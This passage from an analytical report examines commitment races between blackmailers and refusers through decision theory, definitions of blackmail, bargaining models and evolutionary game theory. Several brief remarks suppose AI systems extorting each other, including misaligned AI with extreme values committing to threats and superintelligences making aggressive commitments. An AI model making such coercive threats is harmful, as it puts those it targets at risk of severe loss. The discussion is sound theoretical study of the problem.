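MacIntosh thinks that Gauthier's later theory also gives conflicting advice. Even if a rational agent can't just decide to carry out a disastrous threat, it may be able to arrange to be brainwashed into wanting to. If this is the only way to prevent an attack, the theory implies both that the agent should arrange it, because failing to do so would be self-damaging, and that the agent shouldn't, because the theory treats the resulting intention as irrational.

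MacIntosh's solution is for rational agents to sometimes change what they want. If intending to retaliate would serve your present aims, you should first acquire aims that retaliation itself would serve. A leader who wants only to minimise harm might need to become someone who wants to punish attackers. Then if deterrence fails, retaliating serves the leader's new aims and is not irrational by them.

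The boss could use this method. If exposing defiant mayors gave the boss satisfaction worth more than 1, the boss would do better by exposing them than by staying silent. The boss would then threaten even a mayor who was certain to refuse, without needing hypnosis. By Parfit's definition, this would be a warning, not a threat.

The mayor could also learn to enjoy defiance, but that satisfaction would have to be worth more than 90 to make refusing better than paying. If the mayor and the boss both succeeded, each would prefer the clash to giving way. MacIntosh's proposal therefore makes refusal and execution rational in the same way, although the mayor's preferences would have to change much more than the boss's.

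### Judging the act or the policy

The debate about functional decision theory has reopened this dispute. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, criticises the theory for recommending that people refuse blackmail even when paying would cost almost nothing. He imagines someone whose indiscretion would ruin them if it became public, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will respond, but not infallible. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would send no useful signal.

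Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Defenders of the theory point out that people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz considers this irrelevant to someone already being blackmailed, who can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

Defenders of functional decision theory also argue that agents who follow it do better. Schwarz answers that this depends on which agents we compare. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse are ruined. Over a whole lifetime, refusers may do better because they face blackmail less often. An engineer designing an agent would have good reason to care about its whole lifetime, but even then, which theory does better would depend on the environment. If someone set out to punish agents for using functional decision theory, the engineer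 should give the agent a different theory.

An agent can also resist blackmail without a new decision theory. Schwarz suggests giving an agent that follows ordinary causal decision theory enough pride that it would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than submit. Such an agent refuses because it most wants to refuse, much as in MacIntosh's proposal.

Defenders of updateless reasoning reply that we should judge the policy, not the isolated act. A reader of Schwarz's post argued that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, nobody who would refuse ever receives a threat. The situation in which a refuser does worse than a payer is then impossible, so it can't count against refusing. Schwarz replied that he had meant the blackmailer to be fallible, so the situation can occur.

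A reader pointed Schwarz to another reply, that the victim might be only a hypothetical person whose response the blackmailer is considering. If a victim would refuse, the blackmailer probably won't make the threat in reality, so a victim who finds themselves refusing is probably hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he decides could make him merely hypothetical.

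A third reader pointed out that functional decision theory's recommendation depends on what kind of mistake the blackmailer makes. If some blackmailers threaten people regardless of how they would respond, the theory may recommend paying a small demand. Suppose that the demand is $1, exposure would cost $100,000, and the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay. Someone who would pay then loses $1, and someone who would refuse loses $100,000 if threatened anyway. Refusing is better on average only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in 100,000 people who would refuse. Schwarz agreed that the theory may sometimes recommend paying, but maintained that it still recommends refusing a $1 demand in some possible cases where the blackmailer is sufficiently reliable.

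For the mayor, the corresponding figure is again one case in ten, so judging policies instead of acts doesn't by itself justify refusing a committed threatener. The policy of refusing must also make such threateners rarer.

Judging policies can justify the boss too. If the boss had good reason to think that more than one mayor in 21 would pay, committing to threaten had a positive expected value, and carrying out the threat after a refusal is part of that policy. Anyone who defends the mayor's refusal only because it belongs to a policy worth adopting has to accept the same defence of the boss for carrying out the threat. Parfit and Schwarz would reject both defences and say that whichever side can still prevent the clash should give way.

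## Which differences between threatening and refusing could give one side priority?

In an online discussion of blackmail, one commenter answered the case for refusing with "Two can play that game," suggesting that a blackmailer could commit to deciding whether to blackmail someone without regard to how that person would respond. The replies objected that "this isn't the same game" and called the blackmailer's algorithm defective because it doesn't achieve its goal. On this view, committing not to give in to blackmail is quite unlike committing to blackmail people on whom it doesn't work.

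The symmetry argument shows that both sides gain by committing against an opponent who adapts, but the two roles may still differ in ways that give one side priority. Four proposed differences are supposed to help refusers. A fifth, the size of each side's loss in a clash, helps threateners.

### What does a foreseen commitment achieve?

A refusal achieves its purpose when bosses foresee it, because they then make no threat, whereas threatening a mayor who won't pay achieves nothing. So being foreseen seems to help refusers and defeat threateners.

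But this compares a mayor whose opponent can still adapt with a boss whose opponent can't. If mayors who are still choosing a policy foresee the boss's commitment, they pay, and the boss gets 20 without exposing anybody. And if the boss is already committed, the mayor's refusal doesn't achieve its purpose either. Threatening refusers is an unwelcome side effect of a policy meant to get more mayors to pay, just as refusing the hypnotised boss is an unwelcome side effect of a policy meant to reduce threats.

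The commenter's blackmailer ignores only the result in the individual case. A boss who expects most mayors to adapt has a reason to adopt the policy, but one who expects every mayor to refuse does not. According to another comment in the same discussion, anyone who might ever want to blackmail somebody should therefore publicly commit now to disregarding all commitments to refuse. Anyone who might be a target then has a reason to commit to refusing even sooner, which restarts the race to commit first.

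A mayor who commits to refusing and never meets a blackmailer loses nothing, so even people who don't intend to threaten anyone can adopt the policy as insurance. Committing to threaten makes sense only for someone who is able to threaten harm and expects enough targets to pay, so we should expect committed refusers to outnumber committed threateners. This matters to the mayor, because refusing is worthwhile if it keeps the share of bosses who threaten anyway below one in ten. It also gives a prospective boss a reason to expect less from committing. But these are only reasons to expect refusers to do better, and they no longer apply if a boss has good evidence that the next few mayors will pay.

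### Where would both sides have been without the threat?

Yudkowsky's rule of responding to offers but not to threats depends on telling the two apart. In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, Vladimir Nesov distinguishes them by comparing the target's options with a default in which the other party does nothing. Blackmail leaves the target with two options that are both worse for the target than the default, one of which benefits the blackmailer. In ordinary trade, the options are better for the target than the default.

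The boss's threat is blackmail by this definition. A grocer who won't hand over bread without payment is making an offer, because the customer can walk away no worse off than before.

One difference is that a committed threatener leaves the other side worse off than if the threatener had never existed, while a committed refuser need not. A mayor facing a committed boss would have been better off without the boss. A boss facing a committed refuser can stay silent and get 0, which is what the boss would have got with no mayor to threaten. If they clash, the boss's own act of exposure harms them both.

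Swapping the labels on the two programs can't reproduce this difference, and we can base a principle on it without mentioning either role: no commitment should stand if it works by making others worse off than they would have been without the person who made it. The mayor's commitment satisfies this principle, but the boss's doesn't. The principle even permits Ann's threat over her chocolate, which is sensible because Ben makes her worse off by eating it, and her threat only protects what she would have had without him.

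But people disagree about the baseline. If a passer-by demands $1,000 from you to save a drowning child, Nesov's definition makes this an offer, because the child would drown if the passer-by did nothing. Yet many people would call it extortion, because the passer-by ought to rescue the child for free. When firefighters strike, the city and the union accuse each other of endangering people. Each side compares its position with what it thinks it has a right to expect.

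Deterrence raises the same problem. A robber may threaten to blow up a bank unless the staff hand over the money, and a bank may threaten to blow up its own vault if anyone robs it. Either explosion would hurt everyone involved. We call the bank's policy deterrence because we think the money belongs in the bank. Where ownership is in dispute, each side can describe its own commitment as deterrence and the other's as extortion.

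A refusal can look like a threat. Someone who says "I will reject any offer below half" is promising to do something that hurts them both unless the other person offers more. The no-interaction baseline doesn't distinguish the two in a bargaining problem, because both sides would get nothing without each other and any division leaves them both better off. One commenter imagined the owner of a bauble that can save a civilisation, who will sell it only for at least 99.9 percent of the civilisation's value. The people who buy it end up better off than if the owner had never existed, so the baseline gives them no grounds for refusing.

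### Can a better definition find the line?

Armstrong returned to the baron and the countess in a comic story that tests a definition of blackmail. The baron takes an action that is bad for him in itself and makes sense only if it pushes the countess into doing something that benefits him. The countess would prefer that he couldn't take that action.

The story begins with a clear example, in which the baron leaves embarrassing letters with an acolyte, who has orders to publish them unless the countess hands over a vase. The countess then acquires the left sandal of a winged pair, and the baron hurries to buy the right one so that he can sell it to her at an inflated price. This also fits the definition, because he has no use for a single sandal and she would rather have bought it herself. So does cancelling a donation that would have given the sandal to charity. When a puppy destroys the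 sandal, he pays the god Hephaestus to make another, which stops her from asking the god herself. The sandal has now cost him 19.98 silver pieces, and he commits himself to accepting no less than 20, although he would still profit at 19.99.

The definition covers all of these, but most of them look like trade or hard bargaining. It also isn't enough to ask what would have happened if the baron had done nothing. The countess would have bought the sandal for less, but we don't usually say that a dealer who gets to a shop first has blackmailed the next customer.

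Another test is to consider what the other party would do if it thought the target could not respond to incentives. The boss would not bother to expose a mayor who could not pay, but the grocer would still keep the bread. The legal scholar Einer Elhauge proposes a similar test for when a threat to do something lawful is coercive. A threat is *contrived* if the threatened act would not have happened if no threat had been possible. Otherwise it is a warning, which can only benefit the people who reach an agreement because of it, although the agreement may harm others. Elhauge points out that a contrived threat can still be credible, because making it can strongly affect whether the act happens. The boss's threat is contrived, since nobody would have arranged the hypnosis if it could not extract a payment.

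But the mayor's refusal is also contrived. A mayor who had no way of influencing bosses would pay rather than lose another 90. Each side commits to doing something it would otherwise avoid in order to change what the other does. To distinguish them, we have to add that the mayor is only withholding money while the boss is inflicting a harm, which again relies on a baseline.

Tests of motive also give threateners a reason to change their motives. Under such a test, a passer-by who demands $1,000 to rescue the child is extorting the money if he would normally rescue the child anyway, but offering a service if he truly doesn't care. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* pointed out that this rewards agents for becoming sadistic, because their threats then look like offers. The target has to ask why the agent became sadistic, much as the mayor had to ask where a compulsive boss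 came from. Another commenter objected that "incapable of responding to incentives" isn't well defined, because an agent that ignores one kind of influence must still respond to something.

A threatener can also pass the means of carrying out a threat to someone with different motives. In the television series *24*, a president's former wife knows something that would ruin him, but revealing it would ruin her too, so her threat would be empty. She sells the evidence to his election rival, who would benefit from publishing it. The rival then demands that the president withdraw from the race. The rival's announcement is a warning in Parfit's sense, and each transaction benefits its participants, yet together the transactions have the same effect as blackmail.

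One commenter suggested looking at what the target would like to encourage. Paying blackmailers encourages people to dig up dirt on you, while paying traders encourages people to acquire things you might want to buy. So you want traders to choose you and threateners to choose somebody else. This helps targets work out which policies serve them, even where the moral baseline is unclear. But threateners can ask the same question about their targets. A boss who threatens mayors wants to meet more who pay, and has just as good a reason to adopt a policy that encourages them.

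Nesov suspected that the search was backwards, and that "blackmail" might simply be how it feels when the mind, by some process we don't understand, recommends not cooperating. If so, "refuse blackmail" means only "refuse when refusing seems right", and can't explain why refusing is right. Nesov also asked why a default should matter once the blackmail has happened and the default is no longer possible. The natural reply is that a known refuser would not have been threatened, but this is true only with a responsive boss, which the one in the video is not.

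The baseline therefore gives refusers priority only among people who already agree on what it is and that it matters. In the mayor's case, people can easily agree on what the baseline is, but not that it matters, because decision theory has to work for agents with any preferences, including a boss who doesn't care how well the mayor would have done alone.

### Does a refuser need to know less?

Someone can adopt the rule "never pay" without having heard of a particular boss. The boss, however, has to find a mayor with something to hide, deliver a threat, and be believed. A target might be able to prevent one of these steps.

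It is unclear why a target would verify that a threatener is committed when the target would be better off if the threatener couldn't prove it. One answer is that the threatener has also committed to carrying out the threat if the target refuses to check. A commenter asked how the target came to believe that. This second commitment needs checking too, and the target has no more reason to check it than the first. Another commenter proposed running away from anyone who offers evidence that they can simulate you.

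But the mayor can have a reason to pay without proof that the boss is committed. If refusing leads to exposure with probability *v*, a mayor considering only this encounter does better by paying whenever 100*v* is more than 10, so more than a 10 percent chance that the boss is committed is enough. The boss will make the threat unless at least 95 percent sure of a refusal. So the mayor's commitment may be easier to make, but it has to be far more convincing than the boss's to have any effect.

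Threateners can also benefit from being out of reach. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online review of the book, quotes Schelling's example of a firm that hands its debts to a collecting agency. The agency can deliver the firm's demands, but the firm is no longer available to hear the debtors' pleas or threats. The boss could likewise send the video and then leave the country. If the threat is carried out automatically, a threatener has to get one message through but never has to listen to the answer.

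The rule "never pay" is simple only if it has no exceptions, and a mayor who followed it that strictly would also refuse to pay the grocer. To refuse only threats, the mayor has to recognise them, which in difficult cases requires a model of what the other party would otherwise have done and why. Kokotajlo has imagined giving an agent a classifier that assesses whether a possible situation would amount to exploitation. Opponents might find demands that the classifier misses, and a classifier strict enough to catch them might also make the agent reject good deals.

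An agent may also learn too much about its opponent by accident. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a way for artificial superintelligences to keep slightly overlapping commitments from leading to disaster. The proposal assumes that each side can settle on a commitment without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to be vulnerable to its threats. In 2025 its author became less sure of the proposal, but still gave it a 75 percent chance of working. Relatedly, Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could commit early on to thinking little about what aggressive opponents might do, and use the time to learn about cooperation.

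A refuser may commit before the threatener has a target in mind. But a threatener can also commit before knowing the target, by adopting the rule "threaten whoever turns out to have something to hide". Refusers have a practical advantage where targets are hard to find or reach, because threats are then less likely to succeed, though that difficulty gives a threatener who does reach a target no reason to back down.

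### What would they choose before knowing their roles?

Suppose two agents know that one will become a boss and the other a mayor, but not which. They might agree to ban threats, since threats waste resources and sometimes end in disaster. If so, refusers would have priority because theirs is the policy both agents would have chosen impartially.

The payoffs in the running example don't quite support this, because an agent with an equal chance of either role does better with successful threats than with none. But if a fraction *k* of threats lead to clashes, the combined payoff of the two sides is 10(1 − *k*) − 101*k*, or 10 − 111*k*, which is negative when *k* is above about 9 percent.

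The result also depends on how we compare the two sides' payoffs. Doubling all the mayor's payoffs doesn't change any of the mayor's choices, but it makes the gain and the loss from a successful threat cancel out, so any risk of a clash makes a ban better. The game doesn't determine which scale to use.

Ordinary extortion of money is easier to judge. The target loses what the threatener gains, and the threatener usually spends something to make the threat. If a ransom of 10 costs 2 to organise, the two sides together are 2 worse off even though nobody carries out the threat. An agent who might be on either side would ban such threats rather than require targets to pay. Either rule would avoid clashes, but paying encourages people to spend resources on making more threats.

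A boss who knows that he is the boss may have no reason to care about any of this. Philosophers have long disagreed about the corresponding question in ethics. John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them who they are. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and use the advantages they have. If Rawls is right about what justice requires, the boss's commitment is unjust, but the boss may not care about justice. Gauthier's bargainers don't need to care about justice, but they also have no reason to give up an advantage just because they might have lacked it.

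An updateless agent, like someone behind the veil, judges from before it knows its situation, but it still pursues its own aims using its own earlier beliefs. If it always expected to be a boss, judging from that earlier point gives it no reason to consider how it would have fared as a mayor, so updateless reasoning alone does not bring the veil into decision theory.

The argument is much stronger when roles can change. Imagine two merchants who can each extort 10 from the other at a cost of 2. If both do so, each gains 8 as a threatener and loses 10 as a target, ending up 2 worse off, so both would benefit from a ban. But if only one can make threats, that merchant gains 8 by continuing. A commenter who looked for a compromise between two superintelligences met the same difficulty. They could agree to trade favours instead when each could blackmail the other, but when only one could, moving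 both sides towards the midpoint left the stronger one still making half of its threats.

Ignorance of roles can therefore give refusers priority among agents who are actually uncertain about their future roles or who accept impartiality as a standard. A boss who will never be a mayor and doesn't want to be fair to one has no reason on these grounds to accept that priority.

### Who has more to lose?

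The mayor has far more to lose in a clash than the boss does, which makes the boss the likelier winner.

An agent's values can also make it an easier target, and the broader its concern for others, the more ways there are to threaten it. In one discussion, a commenter observed that somebody could extort an AI that cares about people by threatening to create and torture simulated people. This threat would have no effect on an AI that wanted only to make paperclips. Others replied that one could threaten to melt its paperclips. But making new paperclips and melting them would leave the AI no worse off, so the threatener would have to reach the paperclips it already had, whereas a threatener could create and torture simulated people on its own territory.

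The severity of the clash is a good reason for a target to give way, but it may not give the threatener's commitment priority. The mayor avoids the −100 whichever side gives way, so the severity is a reason for *somebody* to stop the clash and doesn't by itself determine who should. An impartial observer choosing between a mayor who pays and a boss who stays silent would make the same choice if the mayor's payoff from the clash were −1,000.

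The large loss is a reason for the mayor to give way only from the mayor's own point of view, or if the boss can no longer stop. If it also settled who should have committed in the first place, threateners would get priority by finding threats that do very little harm to themselves and a great deal to their targets, and their claim would grow stronger as the harm became more lopsided. Few people would accept that as a principle, although it may accurately describe what happens when a threatener has little to lose.

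### Do the differences add up to an answer?

Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni both expect the differences, taken together, to favour fair and cooperative agents. Kokotajlo suspects that various features of the situation count against aggressive commitments, but is far from confident that their combined effect is strong enough to remove the problem. DiGiovanni doubts that the differences favour fair agents "so strongly that the problem is dissolved."

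Kokotajlo is optimistic mainly because of where agents come from. People already have many habits and norms that protect them from exploitation, and AI systems might learn some of these. Against such opponents, aggression wastes resources and leads to fights. Wei Dai was less hopeful, because people often give in to threats and governments often negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learn from people, or defer to them, might do no better. Kokotajlo answered that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries, because governments suppress it. This is a reason for hope about the outcome, but it depends on a third party strong enough to punish kidnappers, and the mayor has no such ally.

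DiGiovanni agrees that commitments to harm people who refuse are probably rare. He thinks only an agent with extreme values and little to lose would want to make one, but says nobody knows what misaligned AI systems might prefer. He also doesn't see these agents as merely foolish, since committing may have looked worthwhile beforehand.

If committed threateners are rare enough, the mayor is right to adopt a policy of refusing, and most bosses would be wise not to make the video. But neither fact gives a boss who still expects to profit a reason to defer to the mayor's commitment. The baseline and the choice made in ignorance of roles could give a boss such a reason, but only if the boss accepts them before going to the hypnotist.

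## What do game-theoretic models predict when both sides can commit?

A boss who accepts no principle that favours the mayor still has to decide whether to make the video, and the mayor still has to decide whether to see the hypnotist. Game theorists have tried to predict such decisions when both sides can commit and nothing fixes who goes first. Most of their models are about two people dividing money or two firms sharing a market, so we have to ask how far the results apply to threats. But a comment on the LessWrong post *The game theory of blackmail* points out that any trade contains a game of Chicken, because either party can threaten to call it off unless it gets better terms.

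### Demands that are costly to withdraw

Schelling described how two bargainers might both commit and then fail to agree. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) formalizes this. Two players each demand a share of a sum at the same time. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, each decides whether to stick to the demand or accept what the other has offered. If both stick, both get nothing.

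Backing down costs a player either nothing or more than the whole sum is worth. Players don't know which when they make their demands. Afterwards, each learns their own cost but not the other's. A player with the high cost would lose more by backing down than they could gain, and is therefore committed.

Crawford showed that the players may fail to agree, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of this if the high cost is unlikely enough. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, proves the same result in a slightly simpler version of the model, where it holds if each player has less than a 50 percent chance of being committed.

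We can see why with Dutta's payoffs. Suppose that $10 is at stake and each player has a 25 percent chance of being committed. If both demand $5, both get it. If one demands $6.80 instead, an opponent who can back down freely will do so, because holding out for $5 is too risky. If the player demanding $6.80 turns out to be committed, they get it three times in four and nothing otherwise. If they are not committed, they back down and get $5, or $5.90 if the opponent backs down too. On average they get about $5.53, which is better than $5, but there is one chance in 16 that both players are committed and lose the whole $10.

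Dutta also shows that predictions of conflict depend heavily on assuming that backing down carries either no penalty or a ruinous one. If the penalty can take any value in between, and both players learn both penalties, with a little error, before deciding whether to back down, conflict becomes much rarer. It disappears if both players face the same uncertain penalty. A bigger demand leaves the opponent with less to gain by conceding, so the opponent is more likely to hold out. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* builds a longer-running model around this effect, in which bargainers who know each other well agree immediately.

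A boss who asks for more also gives the mayor less reason to pay, but the effect is weak when the threatened harm is large. Even if paying cost 80 instead of 10, the mayor would still lose 20 less by paying a committed boss than by refusing.

### Commitments that may not hold

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, study bargainers who can make irrevocable commitments at a low cost. In the two equilibria where neither side randomises, one side takes everything. In the only symmetric equilibrium, they probably fail to agree, even though each knows how much there is to divide and that the other is rational. As in the commitment game, they can be sure of avoiding a clash only if one side gives way completely.

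A 2008 paper models each attempt to commit as succeeding or failing by chance. By Dutta's account, both bargainers then demand everything. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, both succeed and the bargainers clash with probability *q*². *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* explains that such mutual attempts may be unavoidable if bargainers can try to commit only before negotiations begin and can't be certain of success.

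Suppose that attempts to commit succeed half the time, and that two uncommitted players would split $10 equally. If your opponent tries to commit to taking everything, you get an average of $2.50 if you don't try to do the same. If you do try, you have a 25 percent chance of being the only one committed, which gets you $10, and a 25 percent chance that neither of you is committed, which gets you $5, for an average of $3.75. Trying doesn't make the worst case worse, because conceding to someone who demands everything also leaves you with nothing.

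Refusing a committed boss leaves the mayor 90 worse off than paying, so the mayor isn't in that position. With the payoffs from the running example and the coin flip between responsive agents, the two thresholds from the commitment game also apply to *q*. If the mayor tries to commit, the boss should try too as long as *q* is below 10/11. If the boss tries, the mayor should try only if *q* is below 1/19.

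| How often attempts succeed | Who tries to commit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5.3% of the time | Both | Clash less than 0.3% of the time |
| Between 5.3% and 91% | Only the boss | The mayor pays whenever the boss's attempt succeeds |
| More than 91% | Either side, but not both, unless they randomise | Two equilibria, as in the commitment game |

The bargaining model predicts frequent conflict when commitments are moderately reliable, but here the boss wins without conflict. The middle range is wide because the boss has little to lose from a clash. For the baron and the countess, the range runs only from 4.8 to 5.3 percent, and the countess is the one who commits within it.

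If commitments almost never hold, they should hardly matter. Tatur proves a version of this in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*. As both players' power to commit goes to zero, every equilibrium approaches a generalised form of the Nash bargaining solution. Similarly, the boss and the mayor would return to the coin flip.

### Which firm takes the lead?

When commitments are reliable, some other factor has to determine which of the two equilibria the players reach. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) studies this problem for two firms that choose how much to produce. A firm that visibly commits to a large output can make its rival produce less, but if both commit to large outputs, they oversupply the market and drive the price down. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed this kind of leadership in 1934, thought that theory could not in general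 determine which firm would lead.

In the model, each firm can fix its output in the first period or wait until the second. A firm that waits sees whatever its rival has already fixed. Suppose that the price is 20 minus the total output, and that one firm has costs of 10 per unit and the other has costs of 8. If a firm that commits always chooses the output that would be best for a leader, their profits are:

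| | Low-cost firm commits | Low-cost firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| **High-cost firm commits** | high-cost −4, low-cost 7 | high-cost 8, low-cost 16 |
| **High-cost firm waits** | high-cost 2.25, low-cost 24.5 | high-cost 7.1, low-cost 21.8 |

Each firm wants to lead, and either can do so in equilibrium. To choose between the two equilibria, van Damme and Hurkens use *risk dominance*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's idea that players who don't know which equilibrium to expect will settle on the less risky one. When each player has two options, we take the amount each player would lose by departing from an equilibrium alone and multiply the two amounts. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

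If the low-cost firm leads, it would lose 2.7 by waiting, and the high-cost firm would lose 6.25 by also committing, for a product of about 17. If the high-cost firm leads, it would lose only 0.9 by waiting, and the low-cost firm would lose 9 by also committing, for a product of 8. Risk dominance selects the outcome with the larger product, so the low-cost firm leads. Van Damme and Hurkens prove that this holds for any difference in costs within their model, including when the firms can commit to any output.

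Von Stackelberg had also expected the low-cost firm to lead in his own numerical example, but his reason was that it could hold out longer if both firms committed, since it would lose 487.50 and its rival 593.75. Van Damme and Hurkens point out that this reasoning would favour the other firm if the low-cost firm had much higher fixed costs. Fixed costs don't affect risk dominance, because a firm pays them whether or not it commits.

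Multiplying the losses can give the wrong answer in games with more than two options per side. *Endogenous Price Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1998) models price-setting firms that would each rather follow than lead. Risk dominance again selects the equilibrium in which the low-cost firm leads, although the product of the losses is larger in the other equilibrium. The shortcut is reliable for the commitment game only because each side has two options.

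### Risk dominance in the commitment game

None of these papers applies risk dominance to threats, so the following calculation is this report's own. If the target concedes, the threatener gains *g* and the target loses *l*. If the threat is carried out, the threatener loses *c* and the target loses *H*. When both agents are responsive, a coin flip again decides the outcome, so on average the threatener gains *g*/2 and the target loses *l*/2.

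| Equilibrium | Threatener's loss from departing | Target's loss from departing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener commits, target adapts | *g*/2 | *H* − *l* | *g*(*H* − *l*)/2 |
| Target commits, threatener adapts | *c* | *l*/2 | *cl*/2 |

The refuser's equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant only if *cl* is greater than *g*(*H* − *l*). For the boss and the mayor, *cl* is 1 × 10 = 10 and *g*(*H* − *l*) is 20 × 90 = 1,800, which strongly favours the boss. With the payoffs in *The Blackmail Equation*, *cl* is 100 × 10 = 1,000 and *g*(*H* − *l*) is 10 × 90 = 900, which narrowly favours the countess.

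In this game, risk dominance favours the side whose commitment stays worthwhile at a higher probability that the other side has also committed. The highest such probability is 91 percent for the boss and 5.3 percent for the mayor. It is also 5.3 percent for the countess, who has the same amounts at stake as the mayor, but only 4.8 percent for the baron.

Which product is larger doesn't depend on how we scale the mayor's payoffs relative to the boss's, because doubling all the mayor's payoffs doubles both products. The comparison would favour the mayor only if the boss's loss from exposure were more than 180 instead of 1, or the mayor's loss were less than 10.5 instead of 100.

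If the threatener gains exactly what the target pays (*g* = *l*), the condition for favouring the refuser simplifies to *c* > *H* − *l*. The threatener must lose more by carrying out the threat than the target would lose by refusing instead of paying. The baron would lose 100 and the countess 90, so risk dominance favours her. If he would lose only 80 by revealing the affair, it would favour him.

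The result also depends on the coin flip between a responsive threatener and a responsive target. If the threatener instead gets its way with probability *w*, the refuser's equilibrium is risk-dominant only if *clw* is greater than *g*(*H* − *l*)(1 − *w*). Risk dominance favours the countess if *w* is above 47 percent, but the mayor only if it is above 99.4 percent. In Armstrong's original story, the baron can't get any money without a commitment, so *w* is 0 and risk dominance favours him.

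The refuser's position improves as responsive threateners become more successful, because a side that already gets its way has little to gain by committing.

The prediction also depends on how many chances the two sides have to commit. Van Damme and Hurkens find that if the firms have two chances instead of one, the high-cost firm leads. The low-cost firm expects to lead if both wait for the second chance, so it doesn't risk committing at the first. The high-cost firm can then safely commit at the first chance.

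The boss could make the same mistake. The boss expects to win on the last day for making commitments and so has no reason to risk a clash earlier. The mayor therefore visits the hypnotist the day before, and the boss keeps quiet. With three days, the boss would commit on the first. Van Damme and Hurkens conclude that a model with several separate rounds is unsuitable for commitment. Nobody sets the number of rounds in a commitment race in advance, so it would be rash to predict the winner from the two products alone.

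Even where the prediction is reliable, it selects an outcome and does not justify it, so it gives neither side priority.

### How people use commitments

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants could commit themselves before an Ultimatum game. Each pair had 12 euros to divide. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

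In one version, only the responder could commit in advance to a minimum share. A selfish responder should insist on 10 euros, leaving the proposer no better off than without an agreement. In another version, both could commit at the same time. The proposer gains nothing by committing, because a proposer who stays flexible can see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that. Committing may also make an agreement impossible. So theory again predicts that the responder will get 10 euros, at least if the proposer is slightly unsure what the responder will do.

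The participants were much less aggressive. When only responders could commit, they asked for about half or a little more. When both sides could commit, both did, and each asked for about half. By the late rounds, almost every pair in both versions reached an agreement, while participants in the ordinary Ultimatum game were still rejecting offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain this behaviour.

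They also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which proposers could commit first. Responders made much the same commitments whether or not they knew what the proposer had done, so the risk of a clash didn't seem to influence them.

This is encouraging for bargaining, since people who can commit don't necessarily demand everything. But the participants had an obvious demand that both could make without clashing, an equal split. There is no such compromise between "never pay" and "always threaten", because a boss who settled for half the usual payment would still be extorting money from the mayor.

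### Populations of committed and responsive agents

Agents might also reach one of the two equilibria without reasoning their way to it. Evolutionary models assume only that successful types become more common. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, considers a population of "obstinate" agents, whose demands don't depend on their opponent, and "sophisticated" agents, who recognise their opponent's strategy and adapt to it. These correspond to committed and responsive agents.

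When the size of the sum is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the outcome is an equal split. Greedier agents do well against sophisticated ones but get nothing against each other or anyone who insists on half. When the size is uncertain enough, flexibility becomes useful and sophisticated agents survive. In the 1995 version of the paper, Ellingsen explains that their flexibility attracts greedy agents, which brings back the risk of conflict.

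Greed is risky in bargaining because two greedy bargainers may meet and get nothing. This risk doesn't limit greed in the same way when bosses threaten mayors, because bosses don't threaten each other. A committed boss therefore loses nothing directly when other bosses commit.

We can model this with two separate populations, in which each boss meets a random mayor and the types with higher average payoffs spread. Committed bosses become more common as long as fewer than 10/11 of mayors are committed, and committed mayors become more common as long as fewer than 1/19 of bosses are. The mixed equilibrium, with both shares at these thresholds, is unstable. If the share of committed bosses rises slightly, committed mayors get lower average payoffs than other mayors and become less common, which increases the advantage of committed bosses.

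From almost any starting mix, the populations settle on one of two conventions. Either all bosses are committed and all mayors pay, or all mayors are committed and no bosses make threats. The bosses win if half of each population is committed at the start, but the mayors win if 95 percent of mayors and 2 percent of bosses are.

The next table groups all possible starting mixes by which sides are above their thresholds. The thresholds are 1/19 for barons and 1/21 for countesses.

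| Starting mix | What happens | Bosses and mayors | Barons and countesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only committed threateners above their threshold | Threateners win | 86.1% of mixes | 4.5% of mixes |
| Only committed refusers above their threshold | Refusers win | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Neither above | Both spread, and the first to pass its threshold wins | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Both above | Both decline, and the first to fall below its threshold loses | 8.6% | 90.2% |

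In the last two rows, the result also depends on how quickly each population changes. Adapting faster is an advantage if few agents are committed, because the faster side reaches its threshold sooner, but a disadvantage if many are. Suppose a city elects a new mayor every year but crime bosses keep their positions for life. After a period of frequent clashes, most mayors may have learned to pay before many bosses have learned to stop threatening.

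The percentages treat every starting mix as equally likely, which nothing guarantees, so they are not forecasts. Committed refusers may well outnumber committed threateners at first, but mayors would be sure of winning only if more than ten in every eleven of them were refusers and very few bosses were committed. Letting the same people act as bosses on some days and mayors on others wouldn't remove either convention, because once everyone follows one, nobody can gain by changing what they do in either role.

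Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) study how proposers and responders in the Ultimatum Game learn when both sometimes make random mistakes. They argue that responders are likely to make more mistakes, because a responder who turns down a very small offer loses little, whereas a proposer whose offer fails may lose a lot. As a result, learning can lead to an equilibrium in which proposers make larger offers, even though a responder who received a small offer would do better to accept it.

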